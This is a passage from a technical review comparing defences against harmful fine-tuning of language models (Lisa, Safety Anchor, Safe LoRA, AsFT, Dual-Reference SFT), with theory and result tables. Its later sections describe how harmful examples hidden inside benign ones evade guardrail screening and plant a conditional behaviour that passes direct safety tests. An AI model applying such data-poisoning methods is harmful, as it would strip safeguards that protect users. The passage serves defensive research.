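The safety state minimises $D$ over $\tilde{w}$ with $w$ held fixed, and the user state does the reverse. Mathematicians have studied this alternation for decades for convex (bowl-shaped) functions, and *The Geometry of Monotone Operator Splitting Methods* (2023) calls it the backward-backward algorithm. *The Asymptotic Behavior of the Composition of Firmly Nonexpansive Mappings* (Ariza-Ruiz, López-Acedo and Nicolae, 2014) credits Bauschke, Combettes and Reich with proving that it converges to a solution of a joint problem built from both functions, if a solution exists. *A family of alternating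 projection examples* (Bauschke and Tran, 2026) writes that problem in the same form as $D$, with two points that need not be equal.

A language model's loss is not convex, so the Lisa theorem needs other assumptions. For both $f$ and $h$, the gradients at any two sets of weights must differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the weights. The weights must keep returning close to some point, which they do if they stay within bounds. $D$ must satisfy the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality, which prevents the gradient from becoming tiny while the function is still well above its final value. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (2008) uses the same inequality to analyse a closely related scheme.

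The proof needs $\rho > L$. Under that condition, every cycle lowers $D$ by at least

$$\frac{\rho - L}{2}\Big(\|w_{t+1} - w_t\|^2 + \|\tilde{w}_{t+1} - \tilde{w}_t\|^2\Big)$$

Since $D$ cannot fall forever, the change from one cycle to the next must shrink to nothing. Each state also ends where its own gradient is zero, penalty included. Adding those two conditions gives

$$\nabla f(\tilde{w}_{t+1}) + \nabla h(w_{t+1}) = -\rho\,(w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

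The right-hand side goes to zero, so the left-hand side does too. The speed depends on a constant $\theta$ in the inequality, which describes how flat $D$ is near its final value. The sum of gradients reaches zero in finitely many cycles if $\theta = 0$ and shrinks geometrically if $0 < \theta \le ½$. For larger $\theta$ it shrinks more slowly. For example, when $\theta = ¾$ it shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of cycles.

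The two gradients in that sum belong to different weights, $\tilde{w}$ and $w$. In the one-weight example the sum is $\tilde{w} + (w - 1)$, which is zero at the settled values for every $\rho$. It is zero even without a penalty, when the states are 0 and 1 and the customer's model has lost all its safety. So a sum of zero doesn't mean that the two states agree. Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of the original problem, $f + h$, but this is true only if the two sets of weights are equal. In the example, the gradient of $f + h$ at the weights the customer receives is $2w - 1$. This equals the gap between the states, which is 1 without a penalty, 1/3 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.05 at $\rho = 9$.

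The user state's stationarity condition gives a more useful guarantee. Once the weights converge, the distance between the two states equals $\|\nabla h(w)\|/\rho$, so a stronger penalty brings the states closer together as long as the customer's gradient does not grow as fast as the penalty.

The theorem also does not show that the penalty is necessary. Huang and colleagues argue that it is, because their bound goes to infinity as $\rho$ falls towards $L$, but a bound that grows without limit does not show whether the weights settle. In the example, $L$ is 1, so the run at $\rho = 1$ falls just outside the theorem's condition, yet it still settles. The condition is also hard to check for real models, and the team set $\rho$ to 1 without estimating $L$. The theorem assumes that each state reaches its exact minimum, which is unlikely after 100 steps on small batches.

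### The 2024 results

Huang and colleagues compared Lisa with several other defences on the film-review task. The table shows harmful scores for Llama-2-7B, and its last column gives accuracy on the reviews, averaged over the five harmful ratios. Two-state training and Lisa both used the 100/900 split. For the mixing row, they added 1,000 safety examples to the customer's 5,000.

| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Accuracy |
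|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 34.6% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.6% | 95.3% |
| Vaccine, then standard fine-tuning | 26.6% | 48.5% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 33.8% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 49.3% | 95.3% |
| Two-state training | 34.3% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 43.6% | 94.8% |

Lisa had the lowest harmful score at every ratio of harmful data above zero. With 10% harmful data, it scored 40.2%, against 51.6% for standard fine-tuning. The aligned model started at 33.9%, so Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the increase. With 30% harmful data, it prevented about half. When all the data was harmful, the score was 44.1% with Lisa and 52.6% without.

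Alternating did worse than plain mixing in these tests, though mixing also used a somewhat larger share of safety data. Even with an equal split, alternating scored 46.0%, worse than the 43.9% from mixing. Any advantage Lisa has must therefore come from its limit on drift. The comparison did not include mixing with a drift limit.

Small differences in these scores mean little. For the same setting, the team's tables give both 48.4% and 49.0% for two-state training, and both 40.2% and 40.9% for Lisa. In a separate filtering experiment, also at a harmful ratio of 10%, standard fine-tuning scored 46.2% and Lisa 37.3%. Scores can therefore shift by several points while the gap between methods stays similar.

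Lisa protected less well as the file grew. At a harmful ratio of 10%, its harmful score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 examples to 40.2% with 5,000, while its accuracy rose from 91.3% to 94.8%. The number of epochs was the same, so more examples meant more steps. This matches the one-weight example, in which the penalty slows the model's departure from its starting point, and suggests that a longer run would weaken safety further.

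School mathematics (GSM8K) was harder to learn under the penalty. The team trained three models for 50 epochs, again with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 53.8%, 6.6% | 35.0%, 2.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.3%, 22.1% | 36.8%, 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9%, 24.3% | 36.7%, 28.0% |

Lisa kept all three models within a few points of 35%. Llama lost about a fifth of its accuracy with Lisa, and OPT lost nearly two-thirds of the little it had learned. But Mistral did better with Lisa than without it, perhaps because the penalty kept it from memorising the training problems over 50 epochs. Llama's drop in accuracy may be larger than the table shows, as another run with the default split gave an accuracy of only 14.3%.

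On Mistral, the pattern was similar for two other tasks. When the customer's data was news stories to sort by topic, Lisa cut the harmful score from 52.4% to 40.5%, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.6%. When the data was general instructions, the harmful score fell from 38.5% to 33.1%, and the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 45.6% to 41.4%.

The choice of data probably makes Lisa look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice. The safety examples, the harmful examples and the 1,000 test prompts all came from BeaverTails, and so did the moderation model that judged the answers. The test prompts were new to the model, but a customer's harmful requests would differ more from the provider's safety data than these did. One test used different data, the 100 harmless Alpaca examples that an earlier study found most damaging to safety.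 Lisa left the harmful score unchanged at 33.9%, but standard fine-tuning raised it only to 34.6%, so there was almost no damage to prevent.

Lisa can also be combined with defences that act at other stages. On film reviews, Lisa applied to a model hardened with Vaccine had an average harmful score of 32.9%, compared with 39.6% for Lisa alone and 46.9% for Vaccine alone. In the filtering experiment, training used only the examples that the BeaverTails moderation model did not flag. Averaged over harmful ratios from 10% to 100%, the harmful score was 39.1% with filtering alone, 39.9% with Lisa alone and 34.2% with both. The filter probably did better here than it would on real uploads, because it came from the same project as the harmful data.

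### Which part does the work

Lisa has two parts, alternating between safety and user training and limiting drift. Huang and colleagues removed each part in turn and averaged the results over the same five ratios of harmful data.

| Version | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (standard fine-tuning) | 48.28% | 95.32% |
| Alternating safety data only | 46.12% | 95.18% |
| Drift limit only | 32.46% | 87.02% |
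| Both (Lisa) | 39.58% | 94.75% |

The drift limit alone gave the safest model, slightly safer than the aligned model before fine-tuning. Adding the safety data raised harmfulness by 7.1 points and accuracy by 7.7 points, which seems odd because that data was meant to teach refusals.

The reason is the reference checkpoint. When the provider never trains on safety data, the run has no switching point, so the reference stays at the aligned model and the penalty keeps the weights close to it. In the one-weight example, a reference fixed at 0 holds the weight at $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.5 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.1 at $\rho = 9$. With a moving reference, the same penalties let the weight reach 0.67 and 0.53. Each cycle of Lisa starts where the last one ended, so the model can move far in small steps. This lets it learn the customer's task, but also more of the harmful data.

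On school mathematics, a harder task, the fixed reference prevented learning altogether. With no safety steps, Llama's accuracy after fine-tuning was 4.2%, against 4.3% for a model not trained on the customer's data. The harmful score was 34.0%.

The ablation therefore casts some doubt on excess drift as the explanation. In that explanation, the problem is mainly that the two states move apart, and a limit on drift helps by keeping them consistent with each other. The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that a fine-tuned model is safe to the extent that it stays close to the aligned model. The two are hard to separate because a stronger penalty reduces both the gap between the states and the distance from the aligned model.

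A fairer comparison would also have varied the strength of the fixed penalty. At $\rho = 1$ it kept the model too close to the aligned one. A weaker penalty might have matched Lisa's accuracy with a similar harmful score, in which case the safety data would be unnecessary. The closest test is another baseline, a simplified form of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method designed to stop networks forgetting earlier tasks. It also penalises distance from the aligned model, but it averaged 18.2% accuracy on the reviews and a harmful score of 42.9%, both worse than with the drift limit alone. Such similar penalties should not give such different results, and the difference probably comes from how strongly or in what way the team applied them.

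For Lisa itself, they did vary the strength, using film reviews with a harmful ratio of 10%.

| $\rho$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 40.9% | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

Varying the penalty $\rho$ tests the drift limit directly, because the split stayed at 100/900 throughout. Penalties of 0.1 or less had almost no effect. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 cut the harmful score by another 4.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the default is not the best setting for this task. The same may not hold for mathematics, where accuracy had already dropped at $\rho = 1$.

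The penalty also made the split matter less. Between 900/100 and 100/900, the harmful score on film reviews ranged from 35.3% to 40.9% with Lisa, about half the spread of two-state training. On mathematics the harmful score hardly varied, but accuracy fell from 18.7% to 14.3% as the user state got longer. Huang and colleagues suggest that with few safety steps the penalty holds the model near its starting point. The one-weight example predicts instead that more user steps should bring the model closer to the customer's task, so it leaves out something that matters for real models.

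### Time and memory

Lisa took 125.11 seconds for 1,000 training steps on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, 8.3% longer than the 115.53 seconds standard fine-tuning took for the same number of steps. If the provider adds the safety steps to the customer's training instead of replacing part of it, 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps also means 11% more steps, and the whole run takes about 20% longer.

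Memory use rose by 3.14 GB, from 47.97 GB to 51.11 GB. The team attributes the increase to the saved checkpoint, but two-state training, which needs no checkpoint, already used 50.85 GB, so the penalty adds only about 0.26 GB. The checkpoint is small because the team trained with LoRA, so it needs to hold only the added matrices. A provider that trains all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model would need to store a second full copy, about 14 GB at two bytes per weight.

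Huang and colleagues say Lisa's main limitation is the extra computation, which the provider must repeat for every customer. They tested Lisa only on models whose safety training consisted of example answers. Commercial models usually get reinforcement learning from human feedback as well, and the team lacked the resources to check whether Lisa protects that kind of training.

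## Later tests and variants of drift limits

Three other groups have tested Lisa since Huang and colleagues proposed it. In their tests, Lisa usually reduced the damage from harmful data but sometimes left a model less safe than standard fine-tuning did. Some of this work also casts doubt on the idea behind Lisa, that a model stays safe if its weights don't move far.

### Lisa in other groups' tests

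Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) built *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit that runs different defences under the same conditions. They compared Lisa, Vaccine and plain LoRA by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on seven tasks, where harmful examples made up 0%, 5% or 30% of the training data. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4o-mini also graded answers for harm from 1 to 5.

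When the data was Alpaca with 30% harmful examples, ASR was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with either plain LoRA or Vaccine. The average harm grade was 2.01 with Lisa and 3.53 with plain LoRA. Lisa did worst on harmless data, where its ASR reached 39% on some tasks while the other two stayed between 12% and 25%. Its harm grade reached 3.04, against at most 2.64 for the others, so the model was giving more harmful answers and not just leaving out stock refusal phrases. General ability was similar, with MMLU scores of about 46% for both Lisa and plain LoRA.

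Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, used Lisa as a baseline for their own defence. They trained three models with LoRA for 20 epochs, usually on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives harmful scores, averaged over four tasks in the first row and over harmful ratios from 5% to 30% on film reviews in the next three.

| Test | Standard | Constrained objective | Lisa | Safety Anchor |
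|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, four tasks | 70.7% | 25.1% | 52.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 70.5% | 27.7% | 55.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 69.0% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, film reviews | 67.6% | 27.9% | 57.8% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hidden trigger present | 65.7% | 16.9% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

Lisa had lower harmful scores than standard fine-tuning in every comparison, but two of the three models still scored above 50%. Lisa's accuracy averaged 73.5% over the four tasks, compared with 78.1% for standard fine-tuning, and most of the loss was in mathematics.

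The test may understate how well Lisa works. Lu and colleagues used the settings from the original paper, where a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, but their runs lasted only about 625 steps. If they kept the 100/900 split, each model trained on the safety data once, for 100 steps, and then on the customer's data for the rest of the run.

### Why Lisa can make a model less safe

Hossain and colleagues do not explain Lisa's poor results on harmless data. The safety data is a likely cause, judging from tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AsFT*. They trained models to sort news stories by topic, running Lisa once from an unaligned model and once from an aligned one, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives harmful scores for files of 1,000 examples.

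| Harmful ratio | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.4% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 24.4% | 46.8% |
| Lisa, unaligned start | 26.4% | 24.0% | 27.2% | 31.2% | 22.8% |
| Lisa, aligned start | 2.4% | 12.8% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 20.0% |

When Lisa started from an unaligned model, its harmful score was roughly 25% whatever the customer's file contained. That is much lower than the score for standard fine-tuning at a harmful ratio of 20%, but much higher than the score for standard fine-tuning on clean data. Starting from an aligned model avoided the high score on clean data, but only in a fairly short run. When Yang and colleagues held the harmful ratio at 10% and made the file larger, the aligned start lost its advantage.

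| Examples in the file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 12.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Lisa, unaligned start | 25.2% | 27.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.4% |
| Lisa, aligned start | 5.6% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 24.8% |

With 2,500 examples, the two versions of Lisa ended at almost the same score, about twice that of standard fine-tuning. In a long run, safety therefore seems to depend more on Lisa's own training than on the starting model.

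The BeaverTails safety examples provide weak safety training. The model that Huang and colleagues aligned with them started at a harmful score of 33.9%, far above the 2.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after clean fine-tuning. Lisa produces a compromise between a model that fits the safety data and one that fits the customer's file, and a well-aligned chat model may be safer than both. In that case, every cycle moves the chat model towards a less safe one. The compromise is still safer than standard fine-tuning if the customer's data would have done great damage. In Yang and colleagues' tests on other models, Lisa cut the harmful score of Llama-3-8B from 73.6% to 19.6%. On Llama 2, where standard fine-tuning had done less damage, the score only fell from 17.6% to 16.8%.

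This explanation would also fit Hossain and colleagues' results. Lisa did well on Alpaca, where the run lasted about one cycle, while their runs on film reviews, news and mathematics lasted at least twenty cycles. But they do not say which task gave the 39%, and no group has tested the explanation directly. A provider could test it by replacing the BeaverTails answers with refusals written by the aligned model, as Wang and colleagues did for their safety prefix.

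Another weakness is that a distance penalty restricts learning from harmful and harmless examples equally. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the customer's examples. During training, an example loses weight if the model fits it poorly while also fitting the provider's safety data. This method needs no limit on drift but, like Lisa, depends on the quality of the safety data.

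### Distance and behaviour

The main objection to drift limits is that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a formula that makes this precise. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights, and let $\Delta u$ be the average KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models' answers to a set of safety prompts. For small changes,

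$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities on those prompts respond to a change in each direction.

Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Moving the second by 1, ten times as far, gives ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. Lisa's penalty at $\rho = 1$ reverses these values, giving 0.005 for the move that changes the model's answers and 0.5 for the one that hardly changes them.

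Real models also seem to be more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Yang and colleagues measured how far a model's weights could move in a given direction before its safety failed. On their scale, the limit for Llama 2 was 0.129 along the direction that separates the aligned model from an unaligned one, and 0.010 along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The two limits differed by a factor of 13 for Llama 2, 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

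The sensitive parts of the model can also change during training. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data concentrated sensitivity in the late layers, to which they also attribute the loss of refusals. A penalty that weights every parameter equally gives those layers no extra protection.

### The Safety Anchor experiments

To test the objection, Lu and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B harmful without moving its weights far. They trained it on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on distance from the safe model's weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on 500 film reviews with no penalty moved the weights by more than 2. A provider that flagged models by distance would therefore have flagged the harmless film-review model rather than the harmful one.

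The penalty depends only on how far the weights are from the reference point, so it doesn't stop them from moving around that point at a constant distance. A model with billions of weights has a great many possible settings at the same distance, and some of them are harmful.

This does not prove that Lisa must fail, because the experiment used only harmful data, with no safety data, and a penalty strength of just 0.01. Penalties that weak also did little in Huang and colleagues' tests, although the two scales may not match exactly. A much stronger penalty would have kept the weights closer than 0.9, but it would also have made it harder for the model to learn what the customer wanted.

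Lu and colleagues' own defence limits movement at the model's output instead. At each position, a language model gives every candidate token $t$ a score $h^\top w_t$, where $h$ is the final hidden state (the last layer's internal values at that position) and $w_t$ is a fixed vector for the token. Training can rearrange the earlier layers in many ways, but it can make a different token win only by changing $h$. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs $K$ harmful questions $x_k$ through the aligned model and saves $h$ at the end of each one. The loss during fine-tuning is then

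$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{aligned}}(x_k) \big\|^2$$

The main experiments used eight questions and a $\lambda$ of 50. The harmful score averaged 5.7% over the four tasks, accuracy was about the same as with standard fine-tuning, and training took 7% longer. Using only one question still cut the harmful score on film reviews from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way aligned models represent harmful requests. The hidden states for 100 other harmful questions were much closer to that of a fixed bomb-making question (an average squared distance of 2.5) than the hidden states for 100 film reviews were (6.8), so keeping one harmful question's hidden state in place probably keeps the others in place too.

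The choice of layer to constrain mattered a great deal. Constraining layer 30 of Llama's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 55.9%, because the later layers could still learn to produce harmful answers. Constraining layer 32 gave a score of 5.8%.

Since the constraint applies at the end of the question, it directly protects only the first token of the answer. Tian and colleagues found that a similar first-token term was not enough on its own. The results may differ because their training data was wholly harmful and their penalty had a much lower weight, but it is hard to tell without testing both methods on the same data. The Safety Anchor test questions and harmful training data both came from BeaverTails, so other kinds of requests might be harder to resist. Lu and colleagues note that the method can only preserve the safety a model already has.

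### Limiting direction instead of length

If direction matters more than distance, a provider could let the weights move freely in safe directions and restrict only the others. Safe LoRA does this after training, so it is strictly a repair to the finished model. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned model, which gives a matrix $V$. The base and chat versions of an open model can serve as the pair. They then project the customer's LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto the directions in $V$:

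$$\Delta W \;\rightarrow\; \hat{C}\, \Delta W, \qquad \hat{C} = V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top$$

The projection keeps only the part of the update that lies along the columns of $V$. If $V$ is the single column (3, 4) and the update is (1, 0), the projected update is (0.36, 0.48), and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Safe LoRA replaces the update only in layers where this similarity falls below a threshold, so the other layers keep their full updates.

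The formula has a catch. If $V$ is a square matrix with an inverse, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and the update stays as it was. The exact version did work in Hsu and colleagues' tests, so their matrices were presumably not cleanly invertible. They prefer a version that is about 250 times faster to compute:

$$C = \frac{V V^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This is not a true projection. It rescales each direction by how much alignment changed the layer along it, and if alignment changed the layer only slightly, it shrinks the whole update. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by limiting length after all. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected every layer, the ASR was 3.03%, exactly that of the original model, and the MT-Bench score was 6.34 against the original 6.31. The model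 behaved as if most of the update had gone.

That is a good outcome when the data contains nothing worth learning. On a mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, projecting about 11% of the layers cut ASR from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summary score fell by less than a point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of layers, and ASR fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%. *SafeMERGE* (2025) used the method as a baseline and tuned its threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. It reports that an off-the-shelf instruct model was not a sufficient reference for Qwen-2.

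AsFT uses the same pair of models but acts during training. Yang and colleagues split the update into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder, and penalise the remainder:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \big\| (I - \hat{C})\, \Delta W \big\|^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is 1 by default. Because the penalty applies throughout the run, the layers can adapt to it together, whereas Safe LoRA changes some layers after they have learned to work with the others. On four tasks with Llama 2, the average harmful score was 35.5% with standard fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA, 10.8% with Lisa from an aligned start and 6.9% with AsFT. AsFT also had the highest accuracy. In the PACT team's tests, however, it failed almost completely in some settings.

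It is also unclear how much of AsFT's benefit comes from penalising some directions and not others. Yang and colleagues found that updates from harmful data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 to the alignment direction, so less than a millionth of their squared length lay along it. If updates from ordinary data are similar, penalising everything outside that one direction is almost the same as penalising the whole distance from the aligned model. Projecting onto all the columns of $V$, layer by layer, would exempt more of the update. Penalising only the part along the alignment direction did not reduce harm in their tests, which would be expected if that part is tiny. They did not compare AsFT with a plain distance penalty.

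*OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits direction earlier, before the customer's data arrives. Like Vaccine, it disturbs the model during safety training. Tang, Peng and colleagues argue that the disturbances in earlier methods often conflict with the gradients from harmful data and can accidentally help the model learn harmful features. OASIS removes this conflict by projecting each disturbance at right angles to the harmful gradient, and it concentrates the training on the layers that matter most for safety. Across four models and three tasks, the harmful score was about 60% lower than with competing methods. OASIS places no limit on the customer's update, so a provider could in principle combine it with one of the other methods.

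### Whether safe directions exist

All these methods assume that safety occupies particular directions in the weights, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models and found that the directions derived from safety training amplified useful and harmful behaviour alike. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that refusal training with LoRA put safety into a small set of directions largely separate from the model's existing transformations. Both results can be true, because new refusal training may be separate from what the model already does and still overlap with what it later learns from a customer's data.

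Lu and colleagues argue that harmful directions are too common to block. They trained a model on harmful data eight times, each time restricting updates to a different random set of directions. The harmful score exceeded 65% in all eight runs. The updates were almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01, but they prove that this follows from the random choice, so it does not establish that the eight models became harmful in different ways. The high harmful score in every run is better evidence for their claim, because if only a few directions were harmful, random choices should mostly have missed them.

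Springer and colleagues raise a different problem, that an update which starts in a safe direction may not stay there. Let $g$ be the gradient of the customer's loss at the aligned model and $\nabla g$ the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\, g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, \nabla g\, g$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the second term can have one. The movement into those directions then grows with $t^2$. The change in behaviour grows with the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by about sixteen.

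The argument applies to training with no constraint. Projecting every step away from a fixed set of directions would prevent this drift, but it would not protect the model if the sensitive directions themselves changed, as Springer and colleagues expect. Their experiments tested a score for how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions, and did not measure the $t^4$ growth. The score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but did not work clearly for LoRA, which most of these defences use.

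### The case for a plain distance limit

The formula for behavioural change also provides the best defence of distance limits. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the model's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, then for small changes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lambda_{\max}\, \|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

A limit on distance therefore limits the change in behaviour in every direction, including those nobody has identified. In the two-weight example, keeping the distance below 0.01 keeps the divergence below 0.005 wherever the weights go. But this limit also rules out the harmless move of length 1. A limit on direction would allow that move, but it gives no protection if the provider has picked the wrong directions. If harmful directions are as common as Lu and colleagues believe, a provider could never list them all, which is a reason to prefer a tight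 limit on distance.

Distance limits are also simple and, as Lisa showed, add little overhead. Safe LoRA and AsFT need an aligned model and an unaligned one, and the difference between them has to represent safety. A company that hosts someone else's model may have only the aligned version. Even when both are available, the difference between a base model and a chat model includes everything the chat model learned about following instructions.

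When no unaligned model is available, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the harmful direction from harmful data and keeping the update at right angles to it. At a harmful ratio of 10%, this gave an average harmful score of 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for AsFT with both the aligned and unaligned models and 14.8% for standard fine-tuning.

Lisa needs no second model, but it needs good safety data. A fixed penalty on distance from the aligned model needs neither, so it is worth comparing with both Lisa and AsFT at equal accuracy.

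## Comparing the costs, requirements and results of the three defences

The constrained objective, the safety prefix and Lisa require different things of a provider. The figures below come from the papers that introduced each method, except for one from Zhang and colleagues. The training set-ups differed, so small gaps between columns mean little.

| | Constrained objective | Safety prefix | Lisa |
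|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | The aligned model's probability for each token in the customer's answers; control of the loss | 11 or more safety examples; a secret string; control of every request to the finished model | A safety dataset (10,000 examples in the original tests); a stored copy of the trainable weights |
| Extra training time | 5–7% | About 14% for a file of 100 examples | 8% per step, or about 20% if the safety steps come on top of the customer's |
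| Extra cost in use | None | 150 tokens on every request | None |
| Mathematics accuracy on Llama 2, without and with the defence | 41.7%, 37.4% | About 3 points lower (Zhang and colleagues) | 22.1%, 17.9% |
| Leaves exposed | Harmful text after the opening; long training runs | Requests without the string; harms unlike the safety examples | Much of the damage from very harmful files; well-aligned chat models, which it can make less safe |

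The three defences differ little in training time, but they require different access and data. A company that can change the loss but has no safety data can use only the constrained objective. One that can add examples and system prompts but cannot change the loss can use only the prefix. Lisa requires control of the training loop and safety data good enough that the model benefits from training on it.

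### Harmful text inside ordinary examples

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, ran Lisa and the constrained objective on the same data. Some files held plain harmful requests with full answers, as in earlier work. In the others, every example combined an ordinary question with a harmful one and answered both. Two guardrail models, the kind a provider might use to screen uploads, blocked far fewer of the mixed examples than of the plain ones.

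The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on direct harmful requests after training. The last column is the team's own defence, Dual-Reference SFT.

| Training data and model | Standard | Lisa | Constrained objective | Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% | 60.9% | 25.2% | 2.1% |
| Plain harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 81.3% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
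| Plain harmful examples, Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% | 28.7% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Mixed with mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Mixed with mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 57.7% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| Mixed with mathematics, Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% | 72.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Mixed with summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 77.2% | 65.5% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Mixed with summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
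| Mixed with summaries, Gemma-3-4B | 90.0% | 82.4% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

On plain harmful examples the constrained objective beat Lisa on all three models, and Lu and colleagues found the same ranking in their Safety Anchor tests. When the harmful text appeared alongside a summary, Lisa did better on Llama and Qwen, and the two were level on Gemma. This is expected from the design of the constrained objective, because in the mixed examples the five strongly constrained tokens belong to the ordinary task and the harmful answer comes later, where training is almost standard. The protection that remained in the mathematics files is harder to explain.

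The comparison probably understates how well the constrained objective works. The 25.2% on Llama 2 with plain harmful examples is close to the 29.1% Qi and colleagues measured without learning-rate warm-up, and far above the 4.6% they measured with it. The 20.0% An and colleagues measured after training on dialogue summaries alone also looks like a result without warm-up.

Lisa's effect on accuracy varied by model. With harmful text mixed into the mathematics data, Llama 2's accuracy was 40.6% with standard fine-tuning, 37.4% with the constrained objective and 31.0% with Lisa. On the other two models, accuracy with every method was within about two points of standard fine-tuning.

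Dual-Reference SFT needs a second reference model, a copy of the aligned model that the provider has deliberately trained on harmful data. Let $p$ be the probability the aligned model gives to a token in the customer's file, and $n$ the probability from the unsafe copy. At the settings the team used, the weight on that token's gradient works out at almost exactly

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{2p}{p+n}\right)$$

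A token to which both models give the same probability trains at full weight. If the aligned model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe copy gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.04. The weight stays the same throughout training, whereas the constrained objective's weight starts at 1 and falls only after a token has become more likely. The method also picks out harmful text anywhere in the answer. However, if the customer's file contains a kind of harm that the unsafe copy never learned, the two models will give the harmful tokens similar probabilities, and those tokens will train normally. The method also failed to stop most of the damage on Gemma when the harmful text appeared alongside summaries.

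An and colleagues then added refusals of direct harmful requests to the mixed files. Fine-tuning on these files taught the models to refuse a harmful request on its own but answer it when it came with an ordinary mathematics question. Llama 2 answered 1.8% of harmful requests sent alone and 85.5% of those sent with a question. With the question present, ASR was 71.8% under Lisa, 67.6% under the constrained objective and 26.3% under Dual-Reference SFT. On Gemma, the rates were 84.2%, 80.8% and 19.6%. All of these models would have passed a safety test that used only direct requests.

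### Lisa on newer models

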